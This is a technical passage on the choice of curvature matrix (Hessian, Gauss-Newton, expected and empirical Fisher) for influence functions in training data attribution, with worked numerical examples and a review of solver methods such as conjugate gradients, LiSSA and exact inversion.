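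The output error is simple for the two most common losses. For squared error, $L=\tfrac12(u-y)^2$, it is $u-y$, the prediction minus the label. A classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities $\pi_k=e^{u_k}/\sum_je^{u_j}$. With the cross-entropy loss $-\log\pi_y$, the output error for class $k$ is $\pi_k-1$ if $k$ is the label and $\pi_k$ otherwise. For example, if a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second is the label, the output errors are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1.

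Drawing the label from the model makes these errors average to zero. For squared error, which corresponds to a normal distribution centred on $u$, the average label is $u$. For the three tokens, the errors of the first output are −0.3, 0.7 and 0.7 when the label is the first, second or third token, and

$$0.7\times(-0.3)+0.2\times0.7+0.1\times0.7=0.$$

The second derivatives $\nabla^2u_{ik}$ depend on the input and the parameters but not on the label. When labels are drawn from the model, the errors average to zero, so $R$ vanishes in expectation and $F$ is the average of $J_i^\top A_iJ_i$.

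For these losses, $A_i$ doesn't depend on the label either. It is 1 for squared error. For softmax with cross-entropy it is $\operatorname{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^\top$, which contains the predicted probabilities and nothing else. Averaging over labels then changes nothing, so $F=G$ and

$$H=F+R.$$

For the usual losses, replacing the actual labels with the model's removes the same term from the Hessian as treating the network as linear, which connects the statisticians' choice to the one in machine learning.

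### How far the equality of F and G reaches

Martens credits Heskes with the squared-error case and Pascanu and Bengio with cross-entropy, and proves a general version. The equality holds whenever the log-probability has the form

$$\log p(y\mid u)=u^\top T(y)-\log Z(u),$$

possibly with an added term that depends only on $y$. Here $T$ is some function of the label, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is an exponential family with $u$ as its natural parameters. It corresponds to the canonical link of the previous section, and the label drops out of the second derivative for the same reason. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) states the condition compactly: the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs must be constant in $y$. Kunstner and colleagues add that statisticians knew the result earlier from Fisher scoring, a method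 for fitting generalized linear models.

The condition fails in the detector example. The mean count is linear in $\beta$, so there is no residual term and $G=H$, while $F$ is larger. For a softmax network, however, $F=G$ and $H$ differs from both.

Martens gives an example from neural networks, a model that predicts both the mean $\mu$ and the log-variance $\gamma$ of a normal distribution. If it predicts $\mu=\gamma=0$ and the label is 2, the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the two outputs are

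$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix},$$

which has a negative eigenvalue. The loss is not convex in these outputs, so $G$ loses its main attraction. Averaging over labels drawn from the model instead gives 1 and ½ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so $F$ is fine. Having the network output the natural parameters, $\mu/\sigma^2$ and $-1/(2\sigma^2)$, makes $G$ and $F$ equal again.

$G$ also depends on where one decides that the network ends and the loss begins, which is partly a matter of bookkeeping. $F$ and $H$ don't. Ending the network at the logits gives $G=F$. Kunstner and colleagues show what happens at the extremes. If the loss function includes the entire network, its "outputs" are the parameters themselves and $G=H$. If the network extends past the softmax, its output is the probability $b$ of the actual label, the loss is $-\log b$, and

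$$G=\frac1N\sum_i\frac{\nabla b_i\nabla b_i^\top}{b_i^2}=\tilde F .$$

The phrase "Gauss-Newton matrix" is therefore ambiguous, and $\tilde F$ technically qualifies as one. Kunstner and colleagues propose to exclude it by requiring that the output error could in principle reach zero. The matrix $\tilde F$ fails this requirement because the slope of $-\log b$ is $-1/b$, which is never zero. From here on, we take the network's output to be the logits, or the prediction for squared error, so $G$ and $F$ are interchangeable.

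### Two data points

The matrices can differ even in a model with one parameter. Suppose the outcome is normal with mean $e^{\theta x}$ and variance 1, and the data are $(x=1,\,y=0)$ and $(x=2,\,y=1.5)$. The total loss is lowest at $\theta=0$, where the model predicts 1 for both examples and the first and second derivatives of the mean with respect to $\theta$ are $x$ and $x^2$. The numbers below are sums over the two examples, not averages.

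| At $\theta=0$ | $x=1,\ y=0$ | $x=2,\ y=1.5$ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output error | 1 | −0.5 | |
| Loss gradient | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| $F$ and $G$: squared slope of the mean | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| $R$: error times second derivative of the mean | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| $H=G+R$ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $\tilde F$: squared loss gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Lowering the weight of the second example by a fraction $\delta$ should move the parameter by about $\delta$ times its gradient divided by the curvature, or $-\delta/H$. The optimum after reweighting has an exact formula here, so we can compare:

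| Weight lowered by | True change in $\theta$ | Predicted with $H$ | Predicted with $F$ | Predicted with $\tilde F$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | −0.00253 | −0.0025 | −0.0020 | −0.0050 |
| 50% | −0.347 | −0.125 | −0.100 | −0.250 |

For the small change, $H$ gives a result within about 1% of the correct value, $F$ gives one that is a fifth too small, and $\tilde F$ gives double the correct value. For the large change, all three results are too small. $\tilde F$ comes closest, but only because its overestimate offsets part of the error from linear extrapolation. If the weight drops to a third or less, there is no optimum, because the loss keeps falling however far $\theta$ decreases.

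If we change the labels to −5 and 4, the gradients become 6 and −6, so the slope at $\theta=0$ is still zero. $F$ is still 5 because it doesn't depend on the labels. The output errors are now 6 and −3, so $R=6-12=-6$ and $H=-1$. The loss has a shallow peak at $\theta=0$, and the nearest minimum is at about 0.147. If we lower the weight of the second example slightly, the formula with $H$ predicts that $\theta$ will rise, and the peak does move in that direction. Gradient descent continued from $\theta=0$ would instead decrease $\theta$, which matches the direction predicted with $F$. However, the size of the $F$ prediction isn't justified, because there is no nearby minimum in that direction.

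With a single parameter, replacing one matrix with another multiplies every influence score by the same number. Going from $H=4$ to $F=5$ reduces all scores by a fifth and leaves their order unchanged. The linear datamodeling score, which is a rank correlation, would be identical for the two. (Going from $F=5$ to $H=-1$ would reverse the entire order.)

Two parameters are enough to change the ranking even when every eigenvalue is positive. Take two separate copies of the exponential model, each with its own parameter. Fit one to $(1,-1)$ and $(2,2)$ and the other to $(1,3)$ and $(2,0)$. Both parameters are again stationary at zero, and

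$$H=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&7\end{pmatrix},\qquad F=\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the query gradient is (1, 1) and we give a little weight to one of two new training examples, whose gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1.5).

| Training gradient | Score with $H$ | Score with $F$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| (0, 1.5) | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The example with gradient (1, 0) has more influence than the other example under $H$ and less under $F$. The residual term lowers the curvature along one parameter and raises it along the other, and $F$ includes neither effect. Since $F$ is a multiple of the identity here, it gives the same ranking as the plain dot product.

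### When H and F agree

$R$ is a sum of output errors multiplied by second derivatives of outputs. It vanishes if all the errors are zero, if all the second derivatives are zero, or if the products cancel. Each standard condition for $H=F$ relies on one of these.

In the simplest case, the loss is canonical and the model's outputs are linear in its parameters, as in logistic regression, so the second derivatives of the outputs are all zero. The same is true of the last layer of most classifiers, because the logits are linear in that layer's weights when the other layers are fixed. Influence scores computed from the last layer alone are therefore the same with $H$ or $F$.

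If a network fits every training example exactly, its output errors are zero, so $R$ is zero however strongly the outputs curve. For an imperfect fit, Kunstner and colleagues show that no eigenvalue of $H-G$ (as sums over examples) exceeds $\beta$ times the total absolute output error, where $\beta$ is the largest curvature of any output. In the example with labels 0 and 1.5, the absolute errors add up to 1.5 and the largest second derivative is 4, so the bound is 6. The actual difference is 1, partly because the two errors have opposite signs.

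Lev and Wilson make the same point for influence functions, noting that in many settings $R$ shrinks towards zero as training accuracy improves. For cross-entropy this is less reassuring than it sounds, because $G$ shrinks too. Suppose a classifier with a single logit $u$ gives the correct one of two classes a probability of $1-\delta$. Its output error has size $\delta$, but the second derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is $\delta(1-\delta)$, which is almost the same number. If the correct class is the one with the positive logit, the example contributes

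$$\delta\left[(1-\delta)\,u'(\theta)^2-u''(\theta)\right]$$

to $H$ for a model with one parameter. As $\delta$ approaches zero, both parts vanish at the same rate, and the ratio between them depends on $u'$ and $u''$. The inverse magnifies small curvatures, so this ratio matters more than the absolute difference. With squared error the problem doesn't arise, because $A_i$ stays at 1 while the errors go to zero. The empirical Fisher goes to zero in both cases.

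Martens notes that $R$ vanishes if the errors average to zero at each input, even if the individual errors are not zero, because the second derivatives of the outputs don't depend on the label. If a data set contains the same question ten times, with seven answers of yes and three of no, those ten examples contribute nothing to $R$ when the model assigns yes a probability of 0.7. Long passages of text rarely repeat, so a language model's training data usually contain only one continuation of a given context.

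In very wide networks, $R$ can instead be small because the second derivatives are negligible. Martens and Hong et al. both cite theoretical results that the outputs of a sufficiently wide network stay close to linear in the parameters throughout training. These results assume a suitable random initialisation and, for ordinary gradient descent, a small learning rate. The width required depends on the data, so we can expect $R$ to be small in some networks but can't guarantee it for any particular one.

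The condition closest to classical statistics is a correct model with plenty of data. If the labels really do come from the model's distribution at some setting of the parameters, and there are enough examples to find that setting, then averaging over actual labels and averaging over model labels come to the same thing. *Stochastic learning flow* uses this assumption to equate gradient outer products with the Hessian near convergence. Both parts of the condition are needed, as the exponential model shows. Let the inputs 1 and 2 be equally common, and let the labels be normal with variance 1 around true means of 0 and 1.5. The best parameter is still $\theta=0$. As data accumulate, the matrices per pair of inputs approach

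| True means at $x=1$ and $x=2$ | $H$ | $F$ | $\tilde F$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1.5 (model wrong) | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 and 1 (model correct) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With the wrong model, no amount of data closes the gap, because $H$ is approaching the population Hessian and $F$ is a different matrix.

It is hard to tell from performance whether a model is correct. In three logistic regression problems that Kunstner and colleagues constructed, the correct model classified 73% of examples correctly and the two wrong models at least 85%. Using a wrong model affected only $\tilde F$, since $H=F$ in any logistic regression. A flexible enough network could represent the true distribution, but it also needs enough data relative to its capacity. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) objects that each training input comes with one fixed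 label, so the training set's label distribution for that input puts all its probability on one label. A network can match these distributions only by memorising the labels, which leads again to zero output error and its complication for cross-entropy.

Networks with piecewise-linear activation functions, most commonly the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, satisfy a weaker version of the linearity condition. Botev and colleagues showed that for these networks the blocks of $H$ and $G$ for pairs of weights in the same layer are equal wherever the derivatives exist. If we change the weights of one layer and hold the others fixed, the output is piecewise linear in those weights, so its second derivative is zero except at the kinks. But weights in different layers multiply each other, which produces curvature even if every activation function is the identity.

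Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two weights, $u=w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$. With $x=w_1=w_2=1$, a label of 0.5 and squared error, the output is 1, the output error is 0.5, and

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}1&1.5\\1.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

$G$ and $H$ have the same diagonal, but the eigenvalues of $H$ are 2.5 and −0.5, while those of $G$ are 2 and 0. In a ReLU network, a method that keeps only the within-layer blocks would get the same matrix from $H$ as from $F$, and would miss the negative curvature in both cases. With a smooth activation function, the within-layer blocks can also differ. Hong and colleagues used tanh in their experiments to ensure there was a residual term to study.

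## The empirical Hessian: the exact derivative and its conditions

The argument for using $H$ is that it follows directly from differentiating the condition that defines the minimum, $\nabla J=0$, so nobody has to choose it. It therefore contains the second derivatives of the same loss, on the same examples, with the same labels. Replacing $H$ with $F$ or $\tilde F$ generally changes the answer, so the replacement needs a reason, such as stability or reduced computation.

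As the detector example showed, this argument doesn't depend on a correct model or an ancillary statistic. The examples don't even have to be a random sample.

Another argument for $H$ is that it includes the residual term, which $F$ leaves out. This term multiplies the curvature of the outputs by the output errors, so badly fitted examples weigh heavily in it, and those are often the examples an investigator is looking for. Accurate curvature also matters more in attribution than in training. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that an optimiser can use its compute for more steps instead of more precise curvature, while a more precise inverse may directly improve an influence score.

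The argument is a proof, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. Koh and Liang assumed that the parameters minimise the training loss and that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex. The derivative requires less. If $\theta^\star$ is a stationary point (a point with zero gradient) of a smooth loss and $H$ is invertible there, then by the implicit function theorem the stationary point moves smoothly as the weight changes, whatever the loss looks like elsewhere. It matters that the point is a minimum because training is meant to minimise the loss, and uniqueness matters for predicting what happens when someone retrains from scratch. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues still listed the positive-definite Hessian and the true minimum among the assumptions that neural networks usually violate.

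### Where training stops

Koh and Liang's small convolutional network was not at a stationary point after 500,000 training steps, since another 500,000 lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Their fallback was to fit a parabola to the loss at the current parameters $\tilde\theta$ and find its lowest point. With extra weight $\epsilon$ on example $z_m$, and ignoring the small change in curvature, that point is

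$$\tilde\theta-H^{-1}\nabla J(\tilde\theta)-\epsilon H^{-1}g_m .$$

The middle term represents the remaining training and is the same for every example, while the last term is the usual influence term. An unfinished training run therefore doesn't change how the formula ranks examples, but the scores describe the model at the minimum of the parabola rather than the trained model.

Flat and negative directions do more damage. To see how, suppose the parameters sit at a stationary point, and someone lowers the weight of $z_m$ slightly and resumes training in very small steps. Let $r_k(t)$ be the resulting shift along the $k$-th eigenvector, per unit of weight removed, where $t$ is the number of steps times the step size. If $g_k$ is the component of $g_m$ along that eigenvector, then

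$$\frac{dr_k}{dt}=g_k-h_kr_k,\qquad r_k(t)=g_k\,\frac{1-e^{-h_kt}}{h_k}.$$

With positive curvature, the exponential dies away and leaves $g_k/h_k$, the value in the influence function. For $g_k=1$:

| Curvature $h_k$ | Influence formula, $1/h_k$ | Shift at $t=1$ | Shift at $t=10$ | Shift at $t=100$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 10.0 |
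| 0 | undefined | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| −0.1 | −10 | 1.05 | 17 | 220,000 |

Along the steep direction, the formula becomes accurate almost immediately. Along the direction with curvature 0.1, it is accurate only if training continues well beyond $t=10$. A shorter run produces a smaller shift, much as damping would. With zero curvature, the shift never settles. With negative curvature, the formula has the wrong sign because it gives the new position of the stationary point, while training moves away from that point. A real loss stops resembling a parabola long before the shift reaches 220,000. Small errors in $H$ matter most when an eigenvalue is near zero, since changing it from 0.001 to −0.001 changes its contribution to this score from 1,000 to −1,000.

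Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, also found extremely large negative eigenvalues when they estimated the spectrum of $H$ for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. They used ten steps of the Lanczos method, which estimates the extreme eigenvalues of a matrix by repeatedly multiplying it by vectors. The influence function requires the Hessian of the training loss, which they could not compute because they did not know what OpenAI had trained the model on. They instead measured the loss on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and they call their plot of the spectrum "only indicative". Parameters that minimise the loss on one body of text need not minimise it on another, so the model may have been closer to a minimum of its training loss than the plot suggests.

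The damping term $\lambda$ has to be larger than the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue, and Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, point out that negative eigenvalues are not necessarily small in magnitude in practice. If the lowest eigenvalue is −5, $\lambda$ has to be larger than 5. The damped formula then treats all directions with positive curvature far below 5 nearly alike, including those where one example can have the most effect.

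Some zero eigenvalues are harmless. Take the two-weight network $u=w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$ and fit it to two examples with $x=1$ and labels 0.5 and 1.5. At $w_1=w_2=1$ the output is 1, the two errors cancel, and

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 2 and 0. The flat direction is $(1,-1)$, because raising one weight and lowering the other in proportion leaves the output alone. The two loss gradients are $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(-0.5,-0.5)$, and neither has any component along that direction. The pseudoinverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and ignores the rest, gives the correct answer here.

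The formula also assumes that second derivatives exist and are informative. Koh and Liang tested this with a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss is two straight pieces joined at a kink, similar to the kinks in ReLU networks. The second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink, so $H$ doesn't reflect how close an example is to the kink, and the formula greatly overestimated the effects of removing examples. When they kept the trained parameters but computed the scores with a smooth version of the loss, the correlation with retraining was 0.95.

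### The dispute over fragility

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested the formula on networks of increasing size. The smallest had one hidden layer of five units and classified flowers from the 150-example iris data set, so they could compute and invert $H$ exactly. They removed influential examples one at a time and continued training from the trained parameters. With weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97. Without weight decay $H$ was singular, so they added damping of 0.001, and the correlation fell to 0.51.

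Weight decay and damping both add a multiple of the identity matrix to the curvature. Weight decay is part of the training objective, so retraining includes the same penalty and the formula still gives the exact derivative. Damping is added only to the formula, so the result is no longer exact.

On the same flower data, widening the network from 8 to 50 units reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding depth also reduced it. An inaccurate solver can't explain these results, because Basu and colleagues used the exact inverse. For larger networks they used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The table gives rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss.

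| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The decline with size on MNIST is clear, but weight decay doesn't help consistently, since two of the networks did better without it on CIFAR-10. Each figure comes from one test image and 40 removed examples. Two unrelated lists of 40 numbers would often show a correlation of 0.15 in either direction, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

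On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 for both test images they tried. They doubted the retraining results as much as the scores. When they trained for two more passes without removing any images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large can easily obscure the effect of deleting one image, so they suggested removing groups of examples instead.

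Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the iris experiment 50 times for each network and found that neither width nor depth significantly affected the quality of the scores, even though the largest eigenvalue of $H$ grew with network size, as Basu and colleagues had reported. Epifano and colleagues attributed the decline in quality that Basu and colleagues had found to a lack of repetition. However, they computed influence only for the last layer and retrained only that layer. The loss is convex in the last layer's weights when the other layers are fixed, so their experiment avoided most of the difficulty that depth was supposed to create.

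On larger image data sets they too saw correlations fall sharply as models grew, and here they blamed the tests. In two cases with the same rank correlation, about 0.85, the predicted effects were close to the real ones in one case and very different in the other. They also followed the test loss during retraining. It settled smoothly for the iris network but jumped for the digit network, which suggested that the model had left its original minimum. Removing one of 60,000 digits also changes the weighting of the data far less than removing one of 150 flowers, so there is a smaller effect to detect. They concluded that the tests were flawed, but said they could not tell exactly where or why they fail.

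Neither group compared $H$ with another curvature matrix, so a poor result for $H$ is not evidence that $F$ would do better. Their results concern how well a derivative at one set of parameters predicts retraining.

### A derivation without a unique minimum

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as drawing a model at random, and ask how removing an example changes the distribution of models. They consider leave-one-out retraining noisy but still meaningful. Removing one example from a large data set barely shifts the distribution, so it takes many runs to see the shift, and even correct influence scores can be expected to correlate poorly with the results of single runs.

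They also derive influence functions from the training process itself, without assuming convexity. The starting point is unrolled differentiation, which applies the chain rule to every training step in turn. If $r_t$ is the derivative of the parameters at step $t$ with respect to the weight removed from $z_m$, then

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,r_t+\eta_t\,b_t,$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size, $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch, and $b_t$ is the contribution of $z_m$ to the batch gradient (zero if $z_m$ isn't in the batch). This is a noisy, step-by-step version of the equation behind the table of shifts above. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, $r_t$ converges to the pseudoinverse of $H$ times $g_m$, plus an unknown part along flat directions. The proof covers runs of stochastic gradient descent that end at a local minimum, under these conditions:

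- The Hessian of the training loss and the gradient of $z_m$ are bounded and change at a limited rate as the parameters move.
- The step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum, so the steps shrink without shrinking too fast.
- The parameters and $r_t$ stay bounded.
- At every local minimum, $g_m$ has no component along the flat directions of $H$.
- The nonzero eigenvalues of $H$ at the minima all exceed some fixed positive number.
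- Near the minima, gradient descent in infinitesimal steps settles fast enough for its path to have a bounded length in a suitable sense.

The theorem allows for many minima, even whole valleys of them, but not for training that ends at a saddle point. At a saddle point, the loss still falls in some direction and $r_t$ diverges, as in the last row of the table.

The limit contains $H$, not $F$, so this result strengthens the case for the empirical Hessian when the theorem's conditions hold. The fifth condition is hard to meet in practice. If the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is $10^{-6}$, the shift along that direction settles only after the step sizes add up to several million. The theorem is also limited to plain stochastic gradient descent, while Koh and Liang trained even their small network with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step.

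In an experiment on predicting concrete strength, the correlation between unrolled differentiation and influence functions rose to about 0.9 late in training. The gradient of the measured behaviour had only a tiny component along the flat directions, so the unknown part of the limit hardly affected the predictions.

A second derivation ignores the training steps and assumes that a run ends at parameters $\theta$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta J(\theta)}$. As $\beta$ grows, the probability concentrates on the global minima. Mlodozeniec and colleagues look for the small shift that, applied to each model drawn from the original distribution, best reproduces the distribution without $z_m$. To leading order, this shift is the influence function. The result requires, among other conditions, that the loss on $z_m$ is the same at all global minima. Otherwise, removing the example would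 also change which minima are most likely, and small shifts can't move a model between distant minima.

### Solving without the matrix

Even where every premise holds, $H$ is too large to write down, with $10^{18}$ entries for a model with a billion parameters. Iterative solvers avoid this problem because they need only products $Hv$ with particular vectors. Such a product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$, so two gradients are enough to approximate it:

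$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla J(\theta+sv)-\nabla J(\theta-sv)}{2s}.$$

In the exponential model with labels 0 and 1.5 from the previous section, $H=4$, and this formula with $s=0.01$ gives 4.002. Barak Pearlmutter published an exact method in 1994 that takes about as long as computing a gradient.

Granziol and Juarev made the two-gradient method work for models whose parameters are spread over many processors. Each processor shifts its own share of the parameters, so none of them has to assemble the whole model beyond what an ordinary gradient computation requires. A product then costs two gradient passes plus some minor arithmetic. For a model with 32 billion parameters on eight GPUs, it took 22 seconds on a batch of 80 texts, while an earlier tool took 90 seconds on a batch of 32. The step $s$ needs some care, because a large one blurs the curvature and a small one magnifies rounding errors.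 (They also used these products to test whether curvature between layers is negligible, as layer-by-layer approximations assume.)

The next task is to get from products with $H$ to a product with its inverse. If $H$ is positive definite, then $u=H^{-1}g_q$ is the lowest point of the bowl

$$Q(u)=\tfrac12u^\top Hu-u^\top g_q,$$

because the gradient of $Q$ is $Hu-g_q$. The method of conjugate gradients finds that point as follows:

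1. Start at $u=0$ and take $g_q$ as the first direction $p$.
2. Compute $Hp$, and move along $p$ to the lowest point of $Q$ on that line. The distance is $\rho^\top\rho/(p^\top Hp)$, where $\rho=g_q-Hu$ is the part of the equation still unsolved.
3. Update $\rho$, and choose a new direction by combining it with the old direction so that the next move doesn't undo the progress made so far.
4. Repeat until $\rho$ is small.

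In the two-parameter example from the first section, with curvatures 10 and 0.1 and query gradient $(1,1)$, the first move goes to $(0.198,0.198)$ and the second reaches the exact solution, $(0.1,10)$. With $D$ parameters, the exact solution takes up to $D$ moves, though far fewer often give a good approximation. Each move requires a product with $H$, which takes a pass over the entire training set. Sampling part of the data would take less computation, but the method relies on every product coming from the same matrix, and Wang and colleagues note that it tends to perform poorly with sampled gradients.

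If $H$ has a negative eigenvalue, $Q$ has no lowest point. For some directions $p$, $p^\top Hp$ is negative, and step 2 moves to the highest point on the line instead of the lowest. If $p^\top Hp$ is zero, the step divides by zero. Some other solvers, such as MINRES, can handle negative eigenvalues, but even an accurate solution has the wrong sign along the corresponding eigenvectors for predicting what training will do.

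### LiSSA

Koh and Liang found conjugate gradients slow on large data sets and adapted LiSSA, the "linear time stochastic second-order algorithm" of Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan. It builds on the series $1/a=1+(1-a)+(1-a)^2+\dots$, which holds when $1-a$ lies between −1 and 1. The version with damping works like this:

1. Start with $u_0=g_q$.
2. Draw a random training example or small batch, and compute the product of its Hessian $\hat H_t$ with the current $u_{t-1}$.
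3. Set $u_t=g_q+\left(I-\eta(\hat H_t+\lambda I)\right)u_{t-1}$, where $\eta$ is a scaling factor.
4. After $T$ steps, multiply the result by $\eta$. Repeat the whole procedure a few times and average.

For their logistic regression on 55,000 digits, Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps, with one example per step. The scores were accurate even though the runs sampled 50,000 examples in total, fewer than the training set contained.

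Step 3 amounts to gradient descent on the bowl $Q$, as Klochkov and Liu explain. Without sampling or damping, and apart from a slight difference in the starting point, the component of the result along eigenvector $v_k$ after $T$ steps is

$$(g_q^\top v_k)\,\frac{1-(1-\eta h_k)^T}{h_k}.$$

This is the formula for resumed training with $(1-\eta h_k)^T$ in place of $e^{-h_kt}$, and it fails for the same reason. If $h_k$ is negative, $1-\eta h_k$ is greater than 1 and its powers grow without limit. If $h_k$ is small and positive, the iteration converges slowly. In the two-parameter example, with a scaling factor of 0.1, the steep direction is solved in one step, but the flat one takes about 460 steps to come within 1% of the solution. A larger factor doesn't help much, because the steep direction diverges once $\eta h_k$ exceeds 2.

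Stopping early therefore shrinks the contribution of the flat directions. Wang and colleagues measured the effect by splitting the solution according to curvature, and found that the low-curvature parts were essential for good influence estimates. They inverted a damped $G$, so their result is evidence for computing the inverse accurately, but not for using $H$ in particular.

Sampling can also make LiSSA diverge, even when the expected error shrinks. Suppose there is one parameter, and 1 example in 100 has curvature 100 while the others have none, so the average is 1. If each step uses a single example and $\eta=0.9$, it multiplies the error by 1 in 99 cases out of 100 and by −89 in the other. The average of these factors is 0.1, so the expected error shrinks quickly. But the average of their squares is about 80, and individual runs diverge. With batches of 100 examples, the average square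 falls to about 0.8 and the method becomes stable. *HyperINF* (2024) cites earlier work that questioned whether LiSSA converges reliably.

Klochkov and Liu worked out how to set the scaling factor, batch size and number of steps from the trace and largest eigenvalue of the curvature matrix. For Mistral, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the largest eigenvalue is about 5,600. With damping of 5, they recommend a scaling factor of 0.0002, batches of at least 200 tokens and at least 2,000 steps. The number of steps is inversely proportional to the damping, so damping of 0.05 would require about 200,000 steps. They used $G$ throughout and expect their simple batch-size rule to hold only for that matrix.

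The computation also grows with the number of queries, because each query needs its own solve. Conjugate gradients and LiSSA both start from the query gradient $g_q$ and return only $H^{-1}g_q$, which can't be used to find $H^{-1}$ applied to a different gradient. At 2,000 steps per solve, a thousand queries need two million Hessian-vector products.

### An exact inverse for deep, narrow networks

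Rahimi (2026), in *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert*, computes $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g$ exactly, without iteration. $H$ is dense because changing a weight in one layer can alter the gradient in every other layer, but these effects pass through the network one layer at a time. Rahimi introduces extra unknowns for the quantities passed between layers in the forward and backward passes. This turns the dense equation into a larger system in which each layer's unknowns share equations only with those of neighbouring layers. The algorithm eliminates the unknowns from the first layer to the last, then solves for them in reverse order by substitution.

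For $L$ layers with at most $p$ parameters and $a$ activations each, the cost is

$$O\!\left(L\max(a,p)^3\right)\ \text{operations, compared with}\ O(L^3p^3)\ \text{for ordinary inversion.}$$

The number of operations grows linearly with depth but with the cube of the number of parameters per layer, which is much larger than the cube of the width. A fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so it takes on the order of $10^{18}$ operations, and doubling its width multiplies that by 64. Rahimi's derivation is for the loss on a single input. For the average over a training set, $a$ would have to count the activations of every example.

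Negative eigenvalues stop LiSSA but not this algorithm, because elimination does not require a positive definite matrix. They still reverse signs in the score. Most of the computation depends only on $H$ and the damping, so one factorisation could be reused for any number of queries. Rahimi warns that this kind of factorisation is prone to numerical instability. He proposes the algorithm mainly for speeding up the training of very deep, narrow networks, whereas modern networks are typically short and wide.

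## The expected Fisher matrix: which question it answers

$F$ has no negative eigenvalues, so it avoids the wrong signs that $H$ can produce. For the usual losses, it equals the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ and differs from $H$ only by the residual term $R$. Some researchers defend $F$ as an approximation to $H$ that takes less computation and is safer to invert, but they have to show that leaving out $R$ does little harm. Others argue that damped $F$ is the exact curvature for a question other than "what would retraining do?", and that $R$ doesn't belong in the formula for that question.

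### F as an approximation to H

Lev and Wilson developed the first argument into a method with error bounds, the Approximate Fisher Influence Function. It works like this:

1. Replace $H$ with $F$ in the usual estimate, so that deleting example $m$ moves the parameters by $\frac1N F^{-1}g_m$. Let $v$ be the resulting parameters.
2. If training included a penalty $\Omega(\theta)$ of strength $c$, choose the parameters that minimise $(\theta-v)^\top F(\theta-v)+2c\,\Omega(\theta)$.

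The last step keeps the penalty exact and approximates only the loss, so the method can handle penalties with kinks. One example is the sum of the parameters' absolute values, which has no second derivative where a parameter is zero.

The error bound assumes a loss of the exponential-family type, for which $F=G$. It also assumes that every single example's loss, divided by $N$, has curvature of at least $\mu>0$ in every direction. The distance between the estimate and the parameters after actual retraining is then at most

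$$\frac{2QC_1^2\lVert g_m\rVert}{N^2\mu^2}+\frac{M\lVert g_m\rVert^2}{N^2\mu^3}+\frac{2C_2\bar E\,\lVert g_m\rVert}{N\mu^2}.$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ bound the first and second derivatives of the model's outputs, $Q$ bounds the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs, and $M$ bounds how fast the Hessian changes. $\bar E$ is the average size of the output errors. (The lemma defines it as a sum, but the proof gives the bound with the average.)

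The third term accounts for the error from dropping $R$. With the constants fixed, the first two terms shrink like $1/N^2$, while the third shrinks only like $1/N$. The effect of deleting one example also shrinks like $1/N$, so more data doesn't make the third term small relative to the effect. It becomes relatively small only when the output errors are smaller or the outputs are closer to linear in the parameters. In the exponential model with labels 0 and 1.5, dropping $R$ and using $F$ gave a shift that was a fifth too small, even for tiny changes in weight.

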